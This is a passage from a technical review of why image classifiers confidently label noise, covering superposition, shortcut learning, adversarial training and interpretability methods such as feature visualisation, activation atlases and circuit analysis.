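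*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of a model's behaviour when it matches a verb to its subject. An explanation using these neurons is about as compact as one using features from sparse autoencoders.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in part of another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They still describe some neurons as "genuinely polysemantic", meaning that these neurons have several unrelated functions. Lewis, a co-author, had argued in 2025 that superposition causes adversarial examples.

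However, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 language models and found that larger models need more neurons for each word or word fragment, though a smaller share of their total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons and the largest about 286,000. An explanation with 286,000 parts is not easy to understand, even if each individual neuron is.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that, in AlexNet too, single neurons provide less complete and less interpretable explanations than principal components, the directions in which the network's activations vary most.

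### Whether clean neurons rule out interference

Cammarata's argument weakens part of the case for superposition in image classifiers, because the car example was influential. The improved versions of InceptionV1 also allow a direct test. If a search can fool them as easily as it fools the original, incoherent neurons in the later layers probably don't explain why fooling images work.

Neurons that each have one job can still interfere with each other. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in a transformer's residual stream but not in its neurons. The residual stream is a running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Shone and Dunlap (2026) write in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each neuron adds one fixed pattern to this stream, multiplied by its activation.

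The vision transformers that Stevinson and colleagues tested have 12 layers with 1,536 such neurons each, or 18,432 in total, but their residual stream has only 384 dimensions. Most of these patterns must therefore overlap with others, even if each neuron has a clear function.

The neuron studies also used ordinary inputs, where the strongest activations have most of the effect. Interference depends on many weak activations pushing in the same direction, and ordinary text and photographs rarely produce this pattern. Tigges and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that weak activations are harmless when an optimiser has chosen them.

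Researchers could test this with the same method, by removing the weakest activations while a classifier processes a fooling image. If the classifier lost its confidence in that image but still gave photographs the same labels, the image probably relied on many small contributions. If it stayed confident, a few strong activations would be the more likely cause.

The late-2026 work weakens the claim that individual neurons are uninterpretable mixtures of features more than it weakens the interference account. Most of that work concerns language models, and the overlaps that matter for a fooling image may occur across neurons rather than within single ones.

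### An effect with no single meaning

If interference explains why the network labels the static "lion", the static might activate features that respond to fabric, gravel, a certain shade of green and dozens of other things. These features would be related only by their overlap with the features for lions. A person searching the picture would therefore find no hidden mane, or any other single thing, that explains the label.

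A table could still describe the effect exactly by listing each feature, its activation, its overlap with the target and the product of the two. In the example with 100 weak features, the table would have 100 rows, each with a product of 0.02, and the products would add up to 2.0. Researchers could test this description by suppressing half of the features, which should reduce the false activation to 1.0. They could also use it to repair the network, by retraining it to reduce the largest overlaps.

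The table would do less well on the prediction test, because a person couldn't measure 100 features in a new piece of static by eye.

Finding the rows could also be difficult. When the 100 directions are at right angles to one another, the activations are the same as for a real mane at strength 2. A sparse autoencoder would then probably list only a strong mane feature, which would be wrong, because its penalty on total activation is proportional to 2 for one feature at strength 2, but to 20 for 100 features at 0.2. To find the actual cause, researchers would have to trace the activation back through earlier layers to the pixels.

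Gorton and Lewis's count suggests that real attacks do not usually imitate another photograph's features this closely. The strongly perturbed photographs activated 351 features in the last stage, whereas a perfect imitation would have activated about 126. The extra features may result from the interference, though some could be autoencoder errors, and fooling images might produce a different pattern.

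## How changes in training change what fools a network

The regions where a network is confident, the cues it uses that people ignore, and its overlapping features all depend on training, although the architecture contributes too. Researchers can therefore change the training, repeat the search for images that fool the network, and compare the results. Some have started the search from noise, which makes their results more relevant to fooling images than most work on altered photographs.

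### What the objective rewards

The usual training objective, the negative logarithm of the confidence in the correct label, is called cross-entropy. For an image with the correct label $y$ and logits $z_k$, it is

$$L = -\ln \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}} = \ln\left(1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{-(z_y - z_k)}\right)$$

Each term in the sum shrinks as the correct logit's lead over another logit grows, but it never reaches zero, so a larger lead always lowers $L$. If the correct logit leads each of the 999 others by 12, $L$ is about 0.006. If it leads by 24, $L$ is about 0.00000004. The network predicts the same label in both cases, but training still pushes it towards the larger lead.

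Once a network labels every training image correctly, it can keep lowering $L$ by multiplying all its logits by a number greater than 1. This widens the gaps between logits for static as well as for photographs. Suppose the "lion" logit for some static is 3 higher than each of the others, which gives a confidence of 2%. Doubling all the logits raises this to 29%, and doubling them again raises it to 99.4%, although the network has learned nothing more about lions.

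Weight decay, which penalises large weights, counteracts this growth. But Hein and colleagues used it on all their networks, and a search could still raise the mean confidence of the ordinary networks on noise to 100%. The penalty therefore doesn't prevent extreme confidence, at least at the strength they used.

Training adds up $L$ only over the training images. Two networks with identical outputs on those images therefore get the same total, even if one assigns equal confidence to every label when shown static and the other confidently labels it a lion. The confident answer is a side effect of whatever the network learned in order to tell the training photographs apart, combined with its architecture and starting weights.

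### One pixel out of 50,176

The objective also gives no extra reward for using the cues that people would use. Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, tested how far this holds by adding an artificial cue to the CIFAR-10 photographs. They enlarged each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels and replaced one pixel. The new pixel's position and colour depended on the category, with slight variation between pictures, so all the aeroplanes had a similar pixel in roughly the same place.

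They then trained two standard convolutional networks on these pictures. Both labelled new pictures almost perfectly when the pixel matched the category. When the researchers removed the pixel, accuracy fell to near chance, though ResNet-101 did somewhat better than the other network. When they gave each category another category's pixel, accuracy was at or below chance, because the networks labelled pictures by the pixel rather than the object.

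Even a network that had already reached nearly 90% accuracy on unaltered photographs came to rely on the pixel when Malhotra and colleagues trained it further on the altered ones. Its accuracy then fell to 0% when the pixels were swapped and to near chance when there were none. In another test, only three of the ten categories had the pixel. The network relied entirely on the pixel for those three, even though it learned to recognise the other seven from the photographs themselves.

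Researchers call this shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a cue that works on the training data but isn't what people wanted it to learn. Malhotra and colleagues argue that networks rely on the most predictive cue, which is supported by the finding that a network depended less on the pixel when fewer pictures contained it. When the pixel was in 90% of the training pictures, accuracy on pictures without it was about 70%, compared with about 90% for a network trained on unaltered photographs.

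Networks may also prefer cues that are easy to learn. The formula suggests this because the slope of $L$ with respect to the correct logit is $p_y - 1$, where $p_y$ is the confidence in the correct label. The size of the slope is 0.5 at 50% confidence, but only 0.01 at 99%. Once a cue has quickly produced high confidence, further training therefore does little to make the network learn others. The pixel experiment can't separate the two preferences, because the pixel predicted the label better than anything else in the picture.

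The experiment is artificial, and nobody has shown that ImageNet contains a cue as reliable as this pixel. But the experiment makes the network's behaviour unusually easy to explain. Anyone who knew the rule could try to make a fooling image by hand, with an "aeroplane" pixel on a blank background. It is unclear whether this would work, because Malhotra and colleagues put the pixel only in photographs.

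Malhotra and colleagues reduced the reliance on the pixel by replacing the network's first layer with fixed filters modelled on cells in the visual cortex, which respond to edges and bars. However, accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures fell from about 95% to about 70%, perhaps partly because these networks received the pictures in grey. They also point out that the filters don't stop shortcuts in general, because the network would still use any predictive cue coarse enough to pass through them.

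*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) reports that changing the training pictures can make networks rely more on shape than on texture, and that these networks recognise objects better under many kinds of image distortion. But this kind of training did not make Feather and colleagues' metamers any easier for people to recognise.

### Training against perturbations

Adversarial training changes the objective itself. For every training image, it looks for the small perturbation $\delta$ that increases $L$ the most, then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce $L$ on the perturbed image:

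$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} L(x + \delta, y)\right]$$

A linear approximation shows why this should affect the search for fooling images. If a logit is roughly $w \cdot x$, a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ can change it by at most $\epsilon \lVert w \rVert$, so adversarial training favours a small $\lVert w \rVert$. In the earlier picture with 10,000 pixels and weights of size 0.01, $\lVert w \rVert$ is 1, and changing each pixel by 0.1 can raise the logit by 10. If training reduced $\lVert w \rVert$ to 0.1, the same rise would require every pixel to change across its whole range, from black to white or the reverse.

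Faint static would then no longer be enough, so the search would have to make large changes. Only patterns that separate the labels even after a perturbation, such as stripes or large areas of colour, would still have much influence. People could therefore plausibly see what the search had added, but the result might not look like the object.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019). They started from photographs or noise and adjusted each image along the gradient to raise the activation of one unit in the last hidden layer, without blurring or any other constraint to make the result look natural. For the ordinary network, the resulting images usually looked meaningless and often resembled the starting image. For the adversarially trained network, they contained recognisable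 features, and raising the same unit's activation produced the same kind of feature from different starting images. The real photographs that activated the unit most strongly also showed that feature.

The main comparison used two ResNet-50 networks trained on the same photographs, with the same learning rate and the same number of passes through the data. The search was also the same for both. Adversarial training was the only deliberate difference, so it very likely made the images recognisable.

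The training perturbations were also tiny. The largest one allowed, spread evenly over a picture, would change each value by about two of the 255 brightness steps. The network never trained on noise, yet its response to a search that started from noise changed completely. In this case, at least, training designed for altered photographs carries over to images that begin with no content.

Engstrom and colleagues maximised the activation of internal units, whereas a search for a fooling image maximises the score for a label. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) maximised label scores in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* and obtained realistic images of dogs, birds and other objects. For each label, they measured the average of the real images and how their pixels vary together, then started from random noise with the same statistics instead of pure static. The starting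 image could therefore already contain typical colours and a rough layout, which didn't have to come from the classifier.

Santurkar and colleagues measured the quality of their generated images with the Inception Score, which is high when another network labels the images confidently and the labels are varied. Their ImageNet pictures scored 259.0, above the 233.1 of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. The pictures did much worse than BigGAN's on a second measure, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better). The researchers suggest that their pictures work partly like adversarial examples, which often raise the confidence of other networks too. The Inception Score is therefore a poor test of whether an image looks real to people.

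Adversarial training discourages brittle cues, but it also changes the spread of the confident regions and the amount of superposition. Its success is therefore consistent with all three explanations of fooling images, which are based on geometry, hidden cues and interference. The causal evidence doesn't settle which of them is right.

### What robust networks still get wrong

Adversarial training makes networks less accurate on ordinary photographs. The table gives Engstrom and colleagues' results for ResNet-50. "Perturbed" means that a search could make changes to the photographs up to the size used in training.

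| Network | Ordinary photographs | Perturbed photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine broad categories, ordinary training | 98.01% | 4.74% |
| Nine broad categories, adversarial training | 92.39% | 81.91% |
| 1,000 ImageNet labels, ordinary training | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| 1,000 ImageNet labels, adversarial training | 57.90% | 35.16% |

The loss of accuracy is much greater with 1,000 labels. The network that Santurkar and colleagues used for their ImageNet pictures was only 45% accurate, so a network can guide a search to a convincing picture of an object and still mislabel most photographs.

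A milder form of the training may reduce accuracy less. *MAGIC* (2022) describes a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained against smaller perturbations, that keeps high accuracy and can still guide image synthesis. The method also uses a generative network to narrow the range of possible images, which may account for some of the realism of the results.

Even the most robust networks give confident labels to noise. The most robust network that Salvatore and colleagues tested produced recognisable images for only a few classes, and another with 60% robust accuracy did so only for dogs and horses. On ImageNet, the better robust networks produced recognisable textures and parts of objects.

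Differences in the searches may explain why this result seems to contradict the clear pictures of 2019. Salvatore and colleagues began with uniform noise and stopped at 90% confidence. Engstrom and colleagues took 200 steps with almost no limit on the total change, and Santurkar and colleagues began with noise that resembled the class. A longer search on Salvatore and colleagues' networks might have produced clearer objects, but the images it did produce are still fooling images, because people see noise in them and the network is more than 90% confident.

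Adversarial training also doesn't remove every shortcut. The perturbations in Engstrom and colleagues' training were large enough to erase one of Malhotra and colleagues' pixels and add another elsewhere, so this training should discourage a network from relying on such a pixel. But they wouldn't erase a background of grass, so a network could still rely on that. Santurkar and colleagues found that some adversarially trained classifiers for horses and zebras relied on the background instead of the animals.

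### Training for low confidence

Hein and colleagues tried a more direct remedy, which was to add the missing term for noise to the objective:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i, y_i) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_z\left[\max_k \ln p_k(z)\right]$$

Here $z$ is a noise image and $p_k(z)$ is the network's confidence in label $k$. The new term is lowest when all the labels get equal confidence. Each training batch was half photographs and half noise. To make the noise, the researchers either shuffled the pixels of photographs or chose random values, then blurred the result.

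In a second version, they changed each pixel of a noise image by up to 0.3, looking for the image on which the network was most confident, and trained the network to have low confidence on it. This is adversarial training applied to noise. The table shows the mean confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10, where the lowest possible value is 10%.

| Images | Ordinary training | Training on noise | Training on worst nearby noise |
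|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise after a search | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Perturbed CIFAR-10 photographs | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |
| *Error rate on test photographs* | *8.87%* | *8.87%* | *8.44%* |

Training on noise stopped ordinary noise from fooling the network but had little effect on optimised noise. A network can therefore pass a test on thousands of random images and still be easy to fool with images found by a search. With the second version, the network withstood the search without losing accuracy on photographs. It also became less confident on perturbed photographs, although it had never trained on any.

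The test used the same kind of search as training, with the same kind of starting noise and the same limit of 0.3 per pixel, but ran it for 200 steps instead of 40. A network could resist this search and still respond confidently to images outside that range.

Hein and colleagues' test with multiplied noise, clipped to the valid range, suggests that this happens. The second version reduced the share of clipped images with a confidence above 95% from 99.9% to 3.4% for the CIFAR-10 network, but only from 99.9% to 50.2% for the network trained on house numbers. Yet the house-number network's mean confidence on searched noise was 10.1%. The training had removed fooling images near the noise it used but left many elsewhere.

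Gupta and colleagues found something similar when they retrained ResNet-50 with an extra class for fooling images. The network resisted evolved static but not SPOOF's scattered dots. Neither study tried every kind of search on the same network, so it isn't clear how much of the space of images these methods could cover together.

Training can also use real pictures of unrelated things in place of noise. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) trained detectors on a large additional set of such pictures, and the detectors became better at spotting kinds of unfamiliar input that were not in the set. This helps with the pictures a deployed system is likely to receive by chance. But Hein and colleagues' results with noise show that success on unfamiliar images doesn't imply success on optimised ones, so a test would also have to include a search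 for images that fool the detector.

### Recognisable images without robustness

Even if adversarial training makes optimised images recognisable, a network with recognisable optimised images may still be easy to fool. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a version of the hypothesis that such networks are hard to fool, and built a network to support it.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's network receives several copies of each picture at once. For CIFAR-10, the copies have resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, and each has its own random noise, small shifts and changes in contrast and colour. The network also combines predictions from several of its layers, because perturbations that fool the last layer often leave earlier ones mostly unaffected. Searches against this network produced images that people could recognise. Its reported robust accuracies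 were about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, without adversarial training.

The method was much less robust than it first appeared. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested the released version with stronger attacks, and its robust accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The images were still recognisable, and so were some of the perturbations that fooled the network.

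The search method alone can also make the images recognisable. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, used ordinary CLIP models with no further training. They built each image as a sum of layers with different resolutions, from a single block of colour up to 224 by 224 pixels, and adjusted all the layers together to match a caption:

$$I = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\tanh\left(\sum_r \text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\right)$$

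Here $P_r$ is the layer with $r$ by $r$ pixels, and the tanh function keeps the final values between 0 and 1. The method also shifts the image at random and adds noise during the search. With captions such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland", it produced recognisable scenes. Adjusting the pixels directly against the same kind of model produced the usual noise-like patterns.

The coarse layers help because changing one of their values changes many pixels at once. Suppose one value covers 16 pixels, and the gradient has the same size at each. Their combined effect is 16 times that of one pixel if the gradient has the same sign at all 16, but typically only about four times if the signs are random. The search therefore favours broad shapes over fine static.

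Fort and Whitaker's results show that a network that responds to static can still contain a good deal of information about what a volcano looks like. Static and recognisable images of a volcano can both match the caption, and the search method determines which kind it finds. A meaningless fooling image therefore does not show that the network has learned nothing about the object's appearance.

CLIP can also match a caption to a picture just because the caption's words are written in it, so the search tended to produce images with those words in them. Fort and Whitaker had to discourage this by making the image match the caption "Optical Character Recognition" less closely.

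Engstrom and colleagues used the same search on both networks, so the two studies by Fort and colleagues don't undermine the causal evidence from adversarial training. But the two studies do mean that a recognisable image alone is weak evidence of how the network was trained or how easily it can be fooled.

### When the sensitivity develops

Most of these experiments compare finished networks, so they show that training matters but not when a network becomes easy to fool. Some results on related questions give hints. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) found in *Shape or Texture* that a convolutional network learns most of its information about overall shape in the first few epochs, or passes through the training images. If the same network later becomes more sensitive to static, the cause must be something other than a failure to learn shape.

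Fort and Lakshminarayanan fine-tuned a pretrained network on CIFAR-10 and found that its robustness peaked early, then declined. This fits the idea that later training adds brittle cues or only enlarges the logits. But they measured robustness on perturbed photographs, using a kind of test that Zhang and colleagues later showed to be too weak. The decline could therefore partly reflect changes in how well the test worked.

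The starting weights matter too. *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) tested networks on photographs with reversed brightness, which keep an object's shape but change its colours. Networks with similar accuracy on ordinary photographs could differ greatly on the reversed ones, depending on their starting weights, training data and other choices. Networks trained for the same objective can therefore learn different solutions, even when the pictures have real content. The same seems to be true of fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues' two copies of AlexNet often gave a CPPN pattern the same label, but rarely did both give it with near-certain confidence.

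The effects of architecture and data size are harder to isolate. Gupta and colleagues found large differences between AlexNet, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, but they used pretrained networks, so differences in training could have contributed. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that more data makes a network harder to fool, but they compared a network trained on digits with one trained on photographs, and the two also differed in architecture, number of labels and kind of image. Training one architecture on increasing fractions of the same photographs, with several sets of starting weights for each, would separate the effect of data size from the others.

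## What interpretability research has shown and what it still needs to do

Changing a network's training can show what makes it easy to fool, but not what happens inside it when it labels static "lion". Interpretability researchers study the inside of networks, and one of their best-known tools is feature visualisation. They generate an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron, feature or label, hoping to see what that part of the network responds to.

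People make fooling images with the same method they use for feature visualization. A program starts from noise and adjusts the pixels along the gradient until the target is strongly active. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) includes Nguyen and colleagues' work on fooling images in its history of the method. The same picture could therefore be evidence of what a network has learned or evidence that it has gone wrong.

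### Making the pictures readable

When Olah and colleagues ran the search without constraints, they got images full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns, which they thought were closely related to adversarial examples. They could only partly explain the patterns. Many networks shrink an image as they process it, by skipping positions or merging neighbouring ones, which makes the gradient stronger at some pixels than at others, in a checkerboard pattern.

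To get readable pictures, researchers add regularisers, constraints that favour some kinds of image over others. Some regularisers penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at each step, which suppresses static but also weakens real edges. Others move the image slightly before each step, so only patterns that survive small movements can build up. Olah and colleagues shifted their images by up to 16 pixels, rescaled them by up to 5%, rotated them by up to 5 degrees and then shifted them again. The strongest regularisers use a generative model to keep the image close to realistic ones. The results look most like photographs, but it may be unclear which parts came from the network and which from the generative model.

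Olah and colleagues got better pictures by raising a label's logit than by raising its confidence, which is what Nguyen and colleagues' gradient search did. Suppose the logit for "lion" is 5 and the other 999 are 0, so the confidence is about 13%. A search can reach 99.4% by raising "lion" to 12, but it can also leave "lion" at 5 and push every other logit down to −7, which adds no evidence for a lion to the image. Olah and colleagues weren't sure that this was why the pictures were worse, because confidence may just be harder to optimise.

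Fort and Whitaker's recognisable scenes from ordinary CLIP models suggest that the regulariser may account for much of a picture's readability. But it can't account for everything in the picture, because the same regulariser produces different pictures for different neurons.

*Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) points out that adversarial noise is very unlikely to occur in natural images. It is therefore reasonable to exclude such noise with a regulariser when studying how a network handles photographs. But a regulariser is unsuitable for explaining why a network recognises objects in static, because it excludes those images. A recognisable image of a lion generated from the "lion" label shows that the network has learned something about lions, but not why it gives static the same label.

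Even a picture that is easy to interpret can mislead people about what a neuron responds to. One neuron's picture had eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues generated several pictures for this neuron at once, using a method that favoured differences between them. Some had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responded mostly to fur. The real photographs that activated the neuron broadly confirmed this, and one of them showed a spoon similar to fur in colour and texture.

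### Different paths through the network

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether visualisations show how a network handles photographs. They first built a network for which the answer was clearly no. They took GoogLeNet and chose two of its units, $F$, which responds to feathers, and $D$, which responds to doughnuts. They also trained a small classifier, $E$, to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for a visualisation. In simplified form, a new unit $A$ then combines them:

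$$A = \text{ReLU}(D - kE) + \text{ReLU}\left(F - k(1-E)\right)$$

Here $k$ is a very large number. For a photograph, $E$ is 1, so the doughnut term is zero and $A$ responds to feathers. During a visualisation, $E$ is 0, so the feather term is zero and the search produces an image of a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues did this for every unit in the last layer, and could also make the visualisations show the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

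Training is unlikely to produce this exact circuit, but an ordinary network might also process visualisations and photographs differently. To find out, Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations that visualisations and photographs caused in each layer of an unmodified GoogLeNet. Through the first two thirds of the network, a visualisation of "cat" was about as similar to photographs of cats as to photographs of anything else. Its similarity to photographs of cats rose only in the last third.

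Some rise in similarity near the last layers is unavoidable, because the search optimises for a high score on the cat label. The important finding is that the visualisation reached this score without resembling a cat photograph in the middle layers, where researchers had described units that respond to parts of objects. The search used regularisers, so these visualisations were probably more readable than most fooling images. Static made without a regulariser may well differ from photographs at least as much, but the study didn't test it. The comparison gives only one number per layer, so it doesn't show which features produced the high score instead.

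Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what anyone can learn from such pictures. Suppose a person knows which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and knows both values. If these are 1 and 0, a guess of 0.5 for every other image is never wrong by more than 0.5. For neural networks in general, no rule can guarantee a smaller error, or even a correct answer about whether a new image's activation is closer to the highest or the lowest value.

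The images that activate a unit most and least don't determine how it responds to other images. Suppose two units each take two pixels as input, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One computes $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and the other computes $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$. Both have their highest activation, 1, when both pixels are white, and their lowest, 0, when both are black. But when the first pixel is white and the second is black, the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second unit's is 0.1.

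The theorem concerns guarantees, so a visualisation could still help people make good predictions about real networks, especially together with real photographs. But the theorem also applies to fooling images, since a fooling image is roughly the highest-scoring image a search could find. Studying one piece of "lion" static can't guarantee a correct prediction about the next piece. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them.

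### Explanations that predicted a new mistake

Some researchers have done what that advice implies, by using a visualisation to form a hypothesis and then testing it with a new image. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, made a map of what GoogLeNet represents (this is a different Carter from the one who studied overinterpretation). They built it in four steps:

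1. Run a million training photographs through the network and record the activations at one random position in each.
2. Arrange the million records on a flat map, with similar ones close together.
3. Divide the map into a grid and average the records in each cell.
4. Draw a picture for each average by feature visualisation, and estimate which labels it supports.

The researchers then compared the parts of the map that support similar labels. One difference between "grey whale" and "great white shark" was a detector that seemed to respond both to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball. This suggested that adding a baseball to a picture of a whale might make the network label it a shark. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top label changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball".

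They made similar predictions for other pairs. The network seemed to use its steam locomotive detectors to recognise scuba divers' metal air tanks, so they added something resembling a locomotive to a photograph labelled "snorkel". They also added noodles to a frying pan to get the network to label it a "wok". This worked less well, as they had expected from the map.

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues then tried sets of ten patches on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class. The label changed to the one they had predicted in about two in five photographs, or one in two when they chose the best corner and size for each patch. They also pasted in patches of random noise to check that the objects were not changing the label just by covering up the whale. They tested only one network and did not find a usable patch for every pair of labels. Patches made by an optimiser work far more reliably.

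*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes neurons with written rules instead of pictures. Mu and Andreas studied 512 neurons in a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. For each neuron, a program searched for a combination of labelled concepts that matched the parts of photographs where the neuron was most active. One neuron's rule was "water or river, but not blue". This neuron strongly supports the label "swimming hole", so the rule implies that colouring the water blue should weaken that label. When Mu and Andreas did this, the label changed to "grotto".

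Another neuron, which supports the prediction "clean room", also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor changed the network's prediction from "corridor" to "clean room". Mu and Andreas give individual examples like these instead of an overall success rate.

The blue water changed the label to "grotto" in several other networks trained on the same photographs, so it probably exploits a bias in those photographs. The igloo, however, worked only on the network originally studied. An internal explanation of a fooling image can therefore identify either a cue in the data or a quirk of one network, and testing other networks helps to tell which.

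The rules described the neurons poorly. Mu and Andreas scored each rule by dividing the area that the rule and the neuron both covered by the total area that either covered. With up to ten concepts per rule, the average score was only 0.099. At that score, a rule and a neuron that each covered 100 pixels would share only about 18. The rules still led to correct predictions, so an explanation doesn't need to be complete to be useful.

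### Why a heat map is not enough

These cases pass the three tests for an explanation, but only modestly. The researchers predicted which label an object would produce, changed the image to check, and caused new mistakes by hand, without an optimiser. However, the atlas predictions failed for more than half of the photographs, and in both studies the people making the predictions were experts on their own networks. Most of the interventions changed the picture rather than the neuron, so they are stronger evidence that the baseball matters than of how it matters. All the pictures were also photographs with real content rather than meaningless images.

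A heat map, which colours each pixel according to its estimated influence on the label, would do much worse on a fooling image. For one of Gupta and colleagues' SPOOF images, it would presumably highlight the coloured dots, and for the "lion" static it might highlight most of the picture. It would show where the influence comes from but not what the network detects there, so a person couldn't use it to sort new pieces of static or to draw one. Geirhos and colleagues also note that many heat-map methods have failed simple reliability checks.

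In a vision transformer, a heat map of a feature's activity can even point to the wrong part of the picture, because the model moves information between patches. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) compared the patches where a feature was active with the patches that caused the activation. The test added patches to a blank image, starting with the highest ranked. The feature's activation returned much faster when patches were ranked by a causal analysis than when they were ranked by how active the feature had been in them.

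### Measuring whether a circuit is faithful

A circuit is a set of parts inside a network that together produce some behaviour. Arora and colleagues measure how much of a language model's behaviour a circuit accounts for with

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ could be the gap between two logits. $M$ is the full network, $C$ is the network with everything outside the circuit set to its average activation, and $\varnothing$ is the network with every part set to its average. If the gap is 12 in the full network, 2 with every part averaged and 11 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.9. They also run the reverse test, in which they average out the circuit and keep the rest. If this leaves the gap at 3, the score is 0.1, and a score near 0 means that the circuit contains nearly everything that matters.

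Researchers have begun to apply similar tests to modern vision networks. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, looked for circuits in vision transformers among the connections between their larger components. To find a circuit for "zebra", they paired each photograph with a copy in which another model had painted over the zebra. They then replaced the signals along individual connections with those from the copy, and discarded the connections where this made little difference. Fewer than 10% of the connections were enough to classify photographs of a given class almost perfectly.

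This measure counts only images that show the class, so a zebra circuit could score well and still respond to many things that aren't zebras. Fooling images cause this kind of mistake. The components in the circuit are also large, so a list of connections between them isn't yet an explanation that a person can read.

Żukowska and colleagues showed that identifying a circuit can be useful. They found the circuits that let words written on a picture mislead CLIP, and suppressed the direction that the text produced in the activations. The success rate of attacks with large text fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Random circuits of the same size did not have this effect. The method may be harder to apply to static than to written words, which are a visible cue with an obvious meaning.

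Another approach replaces parts of the network with something easier to read. A transcoder is a second network trained to reproduce what one block of a network does, using only a few features at a time. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders whose features can also contribute to later layers. In one CLIP model, accuracy on 100 ImageNet labels was 80.4% before any replacement, 80.6% with the last two of the 12 blocks replaced, and 68.9% with all 12 replaced at every position in the image.

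The transcoders therefore reproduce most of what these blocks do with photographs, but their errors add up. The errors might be larger for fooling images, because the transcoders were trained on photographs. If a transcoder misses the part of the signal that makes the network classify static as a lion, the readable version of the network would not be fooled, and researchers would learn little from it. The transcoders of Chatzoudis and colleagues also leave out attention, which moves information between positions in a transformer.

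An attribution graph traces how features influence each other and the output. *DifFRACT* (2026) tested such graphs in an image generator by removing one feature at a time from the original model. For features that process the image, the average rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.68, similar to the 0.72 reported for a language model. A correlation of this size can help researchers choose which features to test, but they still need to run the tests.

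Features that look meaningful may have little effect on the label a network chooses. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes features from a network that identifies aircraft. Blurring the parts of a picture linked to those features reduced the evidence for the label more than blurring random parts did. But suppressing the features themselves had a much smaller effect and never changed the label. The network probably had the same evidence in other features.

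### Nobody seems to have traced the static

There seems to be no published study that follows a meaningless fooling image through a network, feature by feature. The closest studies differ from this in important ways. Geirhos and colleagues compared whole layers rather than individual features, and their images came from a search with regularisers. Gorton and Lewis counted active features, but for perturbed photographs. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) includes exploratory plots that compare original, perturbed and randomly noisy images by how many features are active in a vision transformer, how strongly they are active, and how many are the same.

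*Readout Representation* (2025) describes a measure of how much space an image occupies in a network's internal representation. In VGG19, a convolutional network, this measure was zero at every layer for unoptimised random noise, but not for photographs. It would be easy to repeat the measurement on optimised noise. If the result were also zero, the network would be confidently labelling an image even though its activations differ from those for a photograph on this measure.

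### A study that could answer the question

Researchers could now combine these tools in a single study. Most of its parts exist, but no one has carried out the whole study. It would use one well-studied classifier, such as GoogLeNet, and perhaps 20 labels. For each label, the researchers would collect photographs, CPPN patterns, static made by following the gradient, and SPOOF images.

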